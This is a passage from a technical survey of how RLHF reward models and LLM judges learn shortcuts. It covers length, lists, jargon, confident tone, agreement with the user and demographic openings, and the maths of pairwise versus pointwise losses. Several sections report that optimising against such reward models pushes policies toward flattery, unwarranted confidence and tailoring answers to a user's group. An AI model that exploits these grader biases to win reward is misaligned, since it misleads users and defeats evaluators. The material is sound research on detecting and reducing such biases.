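AllenAI's model fits the usual description of sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. It almost always accepts a correct suggestion, and it accepts a wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa's results need another explanation, because a correct hint lowered its accuracy to 60% on questions it had ranked correctly without one. A weak model gets some questions right by luck, and any change to the prompt could undo that, so DeBERTa's 63% probably overstates how far it defers to the user.

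### Expressed confidence

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. This phrase should lower a correct answer's score only slightly, and it should raise a wrong answer's score because a hedged error misleads the reader less. Instead, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the phrase. When only the correct answer included it, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

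A second test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A well-calibrated reward model would score high confidence highest on questions it can answer and low confidence highest on questions it cannot. The correlation between the confidence level that scored highest and the model's correctness ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A policy trained on such scores has some incentive to sound sure whether or not it is right.

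### Openings that name a social group

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of responses. In the main case, they trained a Llama 2 7B reward model on answers from a legal advice forum. This model reads both responses together, unlike a standard Bradley-Terry reward model.

In the first test, the model received the same answer twice with different openings. "I am a woman" beat "I am a man" in 90% of cases, and "I am black" beat "I am white" in 79%. But every opening also beat no opening, with win rates from 91% to 99%. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for answers in which the writer says who they are, plus a smaller preference for some groups over others.

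When two answers differ only in their openings, even a tiny preference for one opening can decide nearly every case. The second test shows whether that preference can outweigh a difference in quality. Without openings, the model's choices matched the forum's votes on 79% of pairs. Accuracy fell to 70% when the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", and to 61% when the worse answer had an opening that named a woman and the better answer had none. When both answers had the same opening, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

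Kumar and colleagues found similar preferences in seven reward models built on different language models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, and concluded that the bias comes from the preference data. This is plausible, and they report that augmenting the data reduces the bias. However, language models also share much of their pretraining text, so the similar results do not rule out pretraining as a source.

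Reward models can also favour some answer positions over others. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, all five of their reward models showed this bias, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

### Traces of the dataset and of the model that wrote the response

Some shortcuts come from how developers assembled the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from five. For each pair they computed

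$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the models give the chosen response an average probability of 95% when the pair is in their training data and 40% when it is not, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55. The models learned that particular pair rather than a general rule that would predict it.

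The researchers then related these scores to 84 annotated features of the responses and to information about the raters. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the best predictor of the scores after the strength of the rater's preference was which model had written the response. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain models and had to memorise the pairs in which those models lost. Human raters tended to favour the same models, so this preference helps predict human choices within PRISM, but it may not help at all in judging a policy that learns to imitate the style.

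In Community Alignment, the other dataset, all the responses to a prompt come from one model, so this trace cannot arise. The reward models did much worse there on held-out pairs from raters with at most secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These raters' English and topics did not differ from those of other raters, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of this group. But the raters may simply have had different preferences, which a model trained mainly on other people would predict badly.

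Fein and colleagues found a weaker link between reward and language models' styles in finished reward models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Similarity to one model's style therefore accounts for at most about 16% of the variation in reward ranks. Some of that may reflect quality, since the test did not control for the responses' content.

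### Raters who favour the feature

A reward model can learn a shortcut by correctly predicting its raters' judgments. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in an assertive or cautious tone, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked a subset for errors themselves.

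The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Overall ratings correlated 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations do not show the direction of influence, because people may also see a good answer as more assertive. But the difference between the crowdworkers' and researchers' error counts suggests that tone affects how people judge facts.

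The crowdworkers gave these ratings as absolute scores, although they saw two answers at a time. Asking for a score instead of a choice was therefore not enough to remove the appeal of a confident tone. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the appeal would have been weaker if they had seen only one answer at a time.

Raters also favour agreement, but less uniformly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference dataset, on 23 features. They then fitted a model to predict the human choice from these labels alone. The model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and truthfulness also made a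 response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

A response can match the user's beliefs because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) distinguishes warranted agreement from flattery in hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment by considering whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This narrows the earlier finding considerably. Raters do sometimes reward flattery, but the choices used to train a reward model also include many cases where agreeing was correct.

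When Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-N sampling gave more truthful answers when they prompted the same reward model with a request for truthful responses, so the model could identify more truthful answers than its ordinary scores selected.

### Data in which the feature and quality coincide

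A feature can appear more often in the responses raters choose even if the raters don't care about it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Raters may have liked these features or something that came with them, and the percentages can't show which. In the controlled test, people liked jargon less than the training labels would suggest, so jargon in the training data probably came with other merits, such as expertise.

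Reward models can come to rely heavily on these coincidences because they are easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair over several rounds of training. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. Its strong predictions favoured longer responses, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter response was the preferred one.

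Verhoeven and colleagues also found that their reward models predicted unseen pairs well when the chosen response was longer or complied more fully with the request. The models memorised many of the exceptions, including pairs where a very short response was chosen. Length and compliance therefore had more influence on predictions for unseen pairs than for training pairs. This matters for RLHF because the policy's responses are all new to the reward model. Sycophancy features contributed little in either dataset. The researchers stress that these results are associations. The results also come from small reward models, although a partial repeat with a larger one led to the same conclusions.

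### What the reward model adds to its labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the training labels with the finished models. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive for models as for people, but the change of sign matters more, because it means that people, on average, slightly disliked what the reward models favoured.

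Some of the apparent exaggeration comes from counting choices instead of measuring scores. Suppose longer responses win 56% of the time, and a reward model learns only this. It gives the longer response a 56% chance of winning, matching the labels, but it scores the longer response higher in every pair, so its skew rate is 100%. Its scores also depend on length alone, which explains how a 55.7% imbalance in WebGPT can occur alongside a correlation of 0.72.

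Even when a reward model of this kind fits raters' preferences without error, optimizing against it can turn a modest preference into a strong one. A 56% chance that raters prefer the longer response corresponds to a gap of 0.24 points, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 11. This does not explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the models often chose the response that people rejected.

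Imbalanced labels only partly explain why reward models favour longer responses. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation between reward and length fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The WebGPT model's accuracy also dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned little besides length.

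They had more success when they added pairs that rank a rejected response to the right prompt above a response to some other prompt. These pairs teach the reward model to use the prompt. Adding them reduced the correlation on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without lowering accuracy.

The language model that a reward model is built on also matters. The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and they accepted wrong suggestions at rates from 24% to 43%. The preference data alone cannot explain that range. The smallest model had one of the higher rates, which suggests that limited ability is part of the cause.

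Earlier stages of reward training can also leave shortcuts in a model. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model before and after its developers added hh-rlhf to its training data. They labelled each response for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 "spoiler" features that the data was not meant to teach, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then regressed the reward on all the features, with a separate constant for each prompt.

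Being harmless lowered the reward by 0.85 points before training on hh-rlhf and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, so the training reduced an existing reward for eloquence without removing it. But the division into targets and spoilers is somewhat arbitrary. Respect for privacy counts as a spoiler because it is not one of the two targets, yet most people would want a reward model to favour it.

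After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are probably due to doubtful labels. GPT-4, labelling the responses independently, agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. GPT-4 and the reward model could share a bias, but a reward model that disagrees with its labels is not always following a shortcut.

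### Adding rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept that response labelled as rejected. They then continued training the models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points respectively. For length, it fell by 3.4 points.

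Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The original models had not favoured these features more often than people did, so there was no excess to remove. In the added pairs, the rewritten response is also always the loser, which teaches a reward model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it.

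## Which shortcuts can a loss on pairs teach, and which a loss on scores?

Rewritten pairs correct a reward model through its training data, but the training loss also affects which shortcuts the model learns. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, while a regression loss also depends on differences between prompts. Length can correlate with approval within prompts but not between them, or the reverse, so each loss can teach a length shortcut that the other avoids.

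### What two responses share cancels out

Training lowers a loss by moving the model's parameters $\theta$ against the gradient, the vector of the loss's derivatives. For one preference label, let $d = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is then $-\log\sigma(d)$, its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-(1-\sigma(d))$, and the chain rule gives

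$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the probability the model assigns to the outcome that did not happen. It is one half when the scores are tied and close to zero when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The difference between the gradients in the last bracket determines which parameters change.

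In a linear model the score is $r(x,y) = w \cdot \varphi(x,y)$, where $\varphi$ lists the features of a prompt and response and $w$ holds one weight for each. The gradient of a score with respect to $w$ is its feature list, so the bracket becomes $\varphi(x,y_c) - \varphi(x,y_r)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

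Suppose there are three features: length in hundreds of words, whether the response opens with a greeting, and whether the prompt is about medicine. The chosen response has the values (3, 1, 1) and the rejected one (2, 1, 1). Their difference is (1, 0, 0), so only the weight on length changes. The greeting is a feature of the responses, but both have one, so this pair provides no information about it. If every response in the dataset opened with a greeting, the weight on that feature would stay at its initial value.

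The gradient of the regression loss is $2\,(r(x,y)-s)\,\nabla_\theta r(x,y)$, and nothing cancels when it is summed over two responses. Suppose both responses have a rating of 4 and the model currently gives both a 3. Adding the two gradients gives $-2 \times (5, 2, 2)$, so the next update raises all three weights, including the weight on length, even though the longer response has the same rating as the shorter one.

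Real reward models usually end in a linear layer too, which turns the network's internal representation $h(x,y)$ into a score. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the Bradley-Terry gradient for this layer's weights has the size

$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\big\|h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big\|$$

The gradient contributions of two responses with similar representations therefore almost cancel. If the scores are tied, a pair at distance 0.2 gives a gradient of size 0.1, and a pair at distance 4 gives one of size 2. Among pairs with similar prediction error, the full gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs, many of which differ by a single decisive mistake, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

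This could encourage shortcuts, because extra paragraphs or a change of format probably move the representation further than one wrong digit does. Xie and colleagues did not test particular shortcuts, but they found that weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance raised accuracy on the reasoning items by more than 5%. Part of the problem arises under any loss, because a linear layer gives nearly identical scores to nearly identical representations.

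### The constant that pairs leave open

A reward model's offset for each prompt cancels in the same way, so $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits the preference labels as well as $r(x,y)$ does, for any function $C$. Statisticians call such a term unidentified, because no number of preference labels can determine it.

How much the comparisons leave undetermined depends on which items people compared, which the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) represents as a graph linking those items. If a chain of games connects every player in a chess league to every other, the results determine all the ratings up to one constant for the whole league. RLHF data is more like thousands of separate leagues. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so every prompt has its own free constant.

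The constant can be nonzero and can vary systematically across prompts. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from comparing responses to the same prompt also affects how its scores differ across prompts. If it learns from pairs that 100 extra words add a point, it will probably score essays above one-line answers, even though no training pair included both. This may be why the offsets that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured carried some information about quality.

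The free constant causes trouble when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the median or minimum of several models' scores means little if each model has a different $C(x)$. For example, if one model's scores for a prompt are all ten points below the others', the minimum will always be that model's score. Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the loss:

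$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

With a small positive $\eta$, the penalty selects the constant that makes the two scores sum to about zero. This makes models comparable but does not recover absolute quality, because two excellent answers and two useless ones are both centred on zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity labels, do not need the penalty.

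Some effects of the prompt vary with the response, so they can change what a policy learns. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that when Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a shift that applied equally to every response would not affect it. But responses also scored higher under the version of the prompt for which the policy had written them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This effect depends on the prompt and response together, so GRPO would reward the policy for tailoring its answers to the user's group.

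### A length shortcut from ratings

Ratings do determine the constant, and a regression model has to fit it with the features it has. Suppose one prompt asks a simple question and has answers of 100 and 200 words, both rated 3. Another asks for an essay and has answers of 500 and 600 words, both rated 5. Within each prompt, length makes no difference to the rating.

The average length is 350 words and the average rating is 4. Measuring length in hundreds of words, the least-squares slope of rating on length is

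$$\frac{(-2.5)(-1) + (-1.5)(-1) + (1.5)(1) + (2.5)(1)}{2.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2.5^2} = \frac{8}{17} \approx 0.47$$

The regression therefore predicts 0.47 more points for every additional 100 words. A model fitted to differences within prompts gives length a weight of zero, because the responses in both pairs differ by 100 words but have the same rating.

The regression looks good by the usual standards, since length alone explains 94% of the variance in the ratings. A good fit to single ratings should also carry over to pairs, because *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on individual scores limits the error in the predicted preferences. The preference error is indeed fairly small here, as the regression gives the longer of two equally good answers a 62% chance of winning instead of 50%. But optimisation magnifies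 this error, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of about 110.

The shortcut appears because the model has no better way to represent the difference between the prompts. If it also had a feature for essay prompts, it could fit all four ratings exactly with no weight on length. A real reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn such features, so the effect should be weaker than in the example. How much weaker probably depends on whether the kind of prompt is as easy to learn as the length of the response. Other features that are common in responses to particular kinds of prompts could also become shortcuts. For example, if answers to programming questions tended to get high ratings, a regression model could come to reward code blocks in answers to other questions.

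### A length shortcut from choices

Now take ten pairs, each with two responses of equal quality to the same prompt, one of them 100 words longer. The raters have to choose, and they choose the longer response eight times. Let $w$ be a Bradley-Terry model's weight per 100 words. In the eight pairs that the longer response won, the gradient pushes $w$ up by $1-\sigma(w)$ each. In the other two it pushes $w$ down by $\sigma(w)$ each. Training stops when the pushes balance:

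$$8\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big) = 2\,\sigma(w), \qquad \sigma(w) = 0.8, \qquad w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

If the raters had instead given every response a 4, the regression would have given length a weight of zero. Recording the ten pairs as ties and training on them as ties would also bring the weight to zero. The loss doesn't determine whether real judges let length settle close calls as often as in this example.

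The loss therefore created the shortcut in the example with short and long answers, where the ratings were fine, but the labels created it in the ten forced choices, which the Bradley-Terry loss fitted correctly. Adding a third method, a squared error on the difference between two ratings of responses to the same prompt, helps separate these two causes.

| Method | Two prompts, short and long answers | Ten equal pairs, longer response chosen in eight |
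|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each rating | 0.47 | 0 |
| Squared error on rating differences within a prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry loss on choices | 0, if choices between equal answers split evenly | 1.39 |

*Weight that each method gives to 100 extra words. The first two rows are in rating points and the third is in log-odds, so their sizes are not directly comparable.*

The zeros in the last column depend on raters giving equal marks to equally good responses. A rater who likes long answers could instead give the longer one a 4 and the other a 3.5. Equal ratings can also hide a real difference in quality, and HelpSteer2's raters often agreed on which of two responses with the same mark they preferred. In that case, eight wins out of ten might correctly reflect a difference that the ratings were too coarse to record.

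*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) mathematically compares ratings with preferences. It models ratings as having systematic human bias and noise. When it models preferences with equally strong bias and noise, it finds no provable advantage for them. So there seems to be no general reason to favor either kind of label without knowing how raters err in each.

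### Ratings with an arbitrary term for each prompt

Developers who already have ratings can fit either each rating or the differences between ratings. Published results are mixed on which works better. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, cite work in which training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning, and experiments on Atari games in which neither method was consistently better. They set out to prove when fitting differences helps, using the same ratings for both methods.

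Their data consist of $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ responses each, so there are $N = N_x N_a$ ratings in total. They assume that the average rating of a response has the form

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x)$$

The learner has to find $f$ within a known set of candidate functions. The term $b(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, including one the candidates cannot represent. It might reflect how hard a question is or how generous its rater was. Because $b(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, it does not affect which response is best.

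Value regression (VR) picks the candidate that minimises the average of

$$\big(f(x_i,y_{ij}) - r_{ij}\big)^2$$

over all ratings $r_{ij}$. Value difference regression (VDR) minimises the average of

$$\Big(\big(f(x_i,y_{ij}) - f(x_i,y_{ik})\big) - \big(r_{ij} - r_{ik}\big)\Big)^2$$

over pairs of responses to the same prompt. VDR does not need to go through all the pairs one by one. Its loss is proportional to what remains of the squared errors after subtracting each prompt's mean error, the same subtraction that turns a pooled correlation into a within-prompt one. VDR is also not the Bradley-Terry loss, since it uses the size of each difference and not just its sign.

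For a list of $K$ candidate functions, Lee and colleagues bound how far the learned scores are from the true ones after subtracting each prompt's average from both. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out constant factors, the mean squared error is at most

$$\text{VR:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{M^2 + MR}{N_x} + \frac{v^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

$$\text{VDR:}\quad \left(\frac{M^2}{N_x} + \frac{v^2 + MR}{N}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

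Here $M$ is the largest score any candidate can give, $R$ is the largest possible rating, and $v^2$ bounds the variance of the noise. The misspecification $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared distance between the true ratings and the closest candidate.

The main difference is $2\varepsilon$, which does not shrink with more data. If $b(x)$ is large and no candidate can represent it, the VR bound stays large as data grows, while the VDR bound goes to zero. The term $MR$ falls only with more prompts in the VR bound, but also with more responses per prompt in the VDR bound. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses each, it is 16 times smaller in the VDR bound. The term $M^2/N_x$ is the same in both, because the learner gains little information about new prompts from extra responses to old ones.

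A larger upper bound does not prove that VR performs worse, so the researchers also constructed a case in which it fails. Scaled to a maximum rating of 8, the case has two prompts and two possible responses, and response 1 is one point better under both prompts. The first prompt adds 6 points to every rating.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True rating of response 1 | 7 | 1 |
| True rating of response 2 | 6 | 0 |
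| How often the data contain response 1 | 25% | 75% |

Response 2 mostly appears under the generous prompt, so its average rating in the data is 4.5, against 2.5 for response 1. The learner can choose between only two candidates. One gives response 1 a score of 1 and response 2 a score of 0, and the other gives each response its average rating. The second candidate fits the ratings better, with a mean squared error of 6.75 against 18, so VR selects it and then always recommends the worse response. With 100 sampled prompts, VR has less than a 0.02% chance of avoiding this mistake. VDR selects the right candidate as soon as both responses appear under the same prompt.

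If response 2 is a long answer and the generous prompt asks for an essay, the mechanism is the same as in the example with 0.47 points per 100 words. It's just as artificial, because a language model can take the prompt into account and neither candidate can.

### Why neither method always wins

When the candidates are linear functions of the features, Lee and colleagues find that VR can be the better choice. Differencing removes the error caused by $b(x)$ but also discards information, and when $b(x)$ is small, that loss can matter more than the error removed.

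The four ratings in the example with two prompts show the trade-off. The slope estimate is more precise when length varies more. With length measured in hundreds of words, the squared deviations add up to 17 around the overall average of 350 words, but only 1 around each prompt's own average. If the ratings have random noise with a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of the slope is 0.12 for regression on all the ratings and 0.50 for regression on differences.

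Regression on all the ratings also has a bias of 0.47, so its typical error is 0.49, almost the same as for regression on differences. With ten times as many prompts of each kind, the typical error is 0.47 for regression on all the ratings and 0.16 for regression on differences, because more data reduces noise but not bias. If the two prompts had no offset between them, the bias would be zero, and regression on all the ratings would be four times as precise as regression on differences at any sample size.

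For linear functions of $d$ features without misspecification, the bounds are, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{VR:}\quad \frac{v^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2\, d}{N^2} \qquad\qquad \text{VDR:}\quad \frac{v^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2\, d_C}{N^2}$$

Here $d_C$ is the number of independent feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt, so it is at most $d$. The constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_C$ describe how unevenly the data cover the features and their differences within a prompt, respectively. Large values mean that a few unusual observations provide most of the information about some direction.

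Either constant can be much larger than the other. If a feature equals 2 in one response out of a hundred and 1 in the rest, $\alpha_0^2$ is about 3.9 and $\alpha_C^2$ is about 50.5, because the feature doesn't differ in 98% of pairs. For a prompt feature that is present in one prompt out of a hundred, alongside a response feature that varies freely, $\alpha_0^2$ is 50.5 and $\alpha_C^2$ is 2, because VR has to estimate the effect of the rare kind of prompt, which differencing removes.

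The researchers varied both influences in a simulation. Each prompt had eight possible responses, split into two groups, and a response's true value depended on its group. For each prompt, the data rarely included one of the groups. The researchers then added a prompt-only term of varying size and fitted both methods to 200 prompts with eight sampled responses each. They measured regret, the average reward lost by taking the response with the highest learned score instead of the best one.

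| Share of responses from the rarer group | No prompt-only term | Term of size 0.5 | Term of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

*Regret of VR minus regret of VDR. Positive numbers favour VDR. Both the true value and the prompt-only term are measured by their root mean square, which is 1 for the true value.*

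With no prompt-only term, VR had lower regret than VDR in every tested condition. But unless the rarer group was missing altogether, VR's advantage was tiny, and VDR's was up to 60 times larger when the term was large. In this simulation at least, differencing is the safer choice as long as the data contain some of the comparisons that matter. It fails badly if they contain none, which for a length shortcut would mean that all the responses to a prompt are about equally long.

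The researchers also mixed the two losses and chose the mixture by cross-validation, which tests each fit on prompts left out of training. They used VDR's loss for this test because VR's would favour fits that absorb the prompt-only term. The chosen mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods whenever both groups were present in the data.

### Tests on language-model responses

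In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets of chat, mathematics, programming and summarisation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each. The researchers represented each response by the average of the model's internal states and took ratings from three existing reward models. They then used VR and VDR to fit linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. For each of the other 200 prompts, each scorer picked one of the 1,000 responses.

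VDR had significantly lower regret for all three reward models when there were at least 64 rated responses per prompt. With 512 responses, its regret was 9.7% and 13.0% lower for two Skywork models and 24.0% lower for ArmoRM. With fewer than 64, it had no such consistent advantage. This limits how far the result applies to ordinary reward model training, where datasets often have only a few responses per prompt (HelpSteer2 has two).

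The source of the ratings may also have helped VDR. The Skywork models learned from preference pairs, so their scores contain a constant for each prompt that their training never determined. Only VR had to fit these constants. Human ratings also contain offsets, from difficult questions or strict raters, but we don't know from this experiment whether they are as large. The gap between the methods might also be smaller in practice, because a fully trained reward model can adjust to prompts more flexibly than the linear scorers can.

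A last experiment used the two kinds of loss to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each reasoning step had a rating based on how often continuations from it reached the right answer. Such ratings naturally contain a prompt-only term, because a hard problem lowers the rating of every step. The pairwise method used a Bradley-Terry-type loss on preferences made from the ratings. With a linear scorer, it solved 16 of 100 test problems, and the method trained on scores solved 15. With a small neural network, the totals were 13 and 10. Each figure comes from a single search run and has a standard error of three to four problems at this sample size, so the differences could easily be chance.

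### Shortcuts that differencing leaves in place

VDR removes only what is the same for all responses to a prompt. A shortcut that varies between them is part of $f$. Suppose that $f(x,y) = q(x,y) + w_L\,\ell(y)$, where $q$ is quality, $\ell$ is length and $w_L$ is the raters' liking for long answers. The difference between two ratings is then, on average,

$$q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + w_L\,\big(\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big)$$

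The prompt-only term is gone, but the length term remains. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, and raters score the longer one half a point higher, VDR learns to add half a point per 100 words. VR learns the same thing if the prompts are otherwise comparable.

Most of the features that reward models overrate can differ between two responses to the same question. These include lists, jargon, vagueness, confidence and willingness to agree with the user. If the ratings favour such a feature, a reward model can learn it from either loss. Lee and colleagues' theory would not count this as an error because it measures success by the average rating, so a scorer that perfectly reproduced every bias of the raters would have zero regret.

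The theory also depends on the assumption that the candidates can represent everything except $b(x)$. Without it, Lee and colleagues prove that some regret is unavoidable for any learning method. In the worst case it is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R\sqrt{\frac{C\log K}{N}}$$

where $C$ grows as the data become less likely to contain the responses that matter. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If a model cannot represent some real difference between responses, such as whether a proof is valid, taking differences will not repair that.

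Rare responses weaken the guarantees even when the assumption holds. For a policy that always picks the response with the highest learned score, the bound on regret is $2\sqrt{C-1}$ times the root mean squared error of the scores. If, for every prompt, a response that could get the highest score has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in the data, that factor is about 200. Any particular 200-word answer is far less likely than that, which makes the factor much larger. The bound can be informative when choosing from a modest set of candidates, but it gives almost no protection once RLHF moves the policy towards text that is rare in the training data.

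## Is a judge that compares two responses easier to sway than one that scores each alone?

Both losses need labels, and many developers now get them from an LLM judge, which can either compare two responses or score each alone. When researchers add a superficial feature to a response, comparisons change far more often than scores do, though some of that difference may come from how the researchers count changes. But on ordinary pairs of responses, comparisons usually match human choices better than scores.

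### Adding a feature to the losing response

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and the 3- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For a comparison, the judge answered A or B, or C for a tie, and they combined its token probabilities over both orders of the two responses. For a score, the judge rated one response from 1 to 7, and they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. For example, a 70% probability of a 6 and a 30% probability of a 7 give a score of 6.3.

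A language model rewrote responses to add one of three features: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (dense vocabulary and complicated sentences) or sycophancy (a very polite and agreeable tone). Its instructions were to keep all facts and figures, including wrong ones. For example, a wrong answer to an arithmetic puzzle became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

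One dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chat models. Each judge first gave a verdict on a pair of responses. The researchers then added a feature to the losing response and counted a flip if it now won. On average, about 35% of verdicts flipped when the judge compared the two responses directly, and 9% flipped when it scored each one alone.

The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts. Each combines a question with three format instructions that a program can check, such as using bullet points or including a keyword. The judges were told to assess only the format, so the correct verdict was a tie when both responses followed all three instructions, even if one sounded more confident.

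| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring alone | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

*Flip rates are averages over the three features on MT-Bench. Ties are for pairs in IFEval-TweakSet that follow the format instructions equally well.*

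A further test used one response that followed every format instruction and a worse one that broke one, two or three of them. Without any added feature, both methods usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate if that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. They report this for the two large judges.

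Comparison also lets a third response influence how a judge ranks the other two. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one of the three. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the position of the replaced response. When a judge scores each response alone, replacing one cannot affect the scores of the others.

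### Do scores resist the feature or miss it?

A low flip rate for scores may mean that the feature has little effect on the judge's assessment of a single response, or that the effect is too small to show on the scale.

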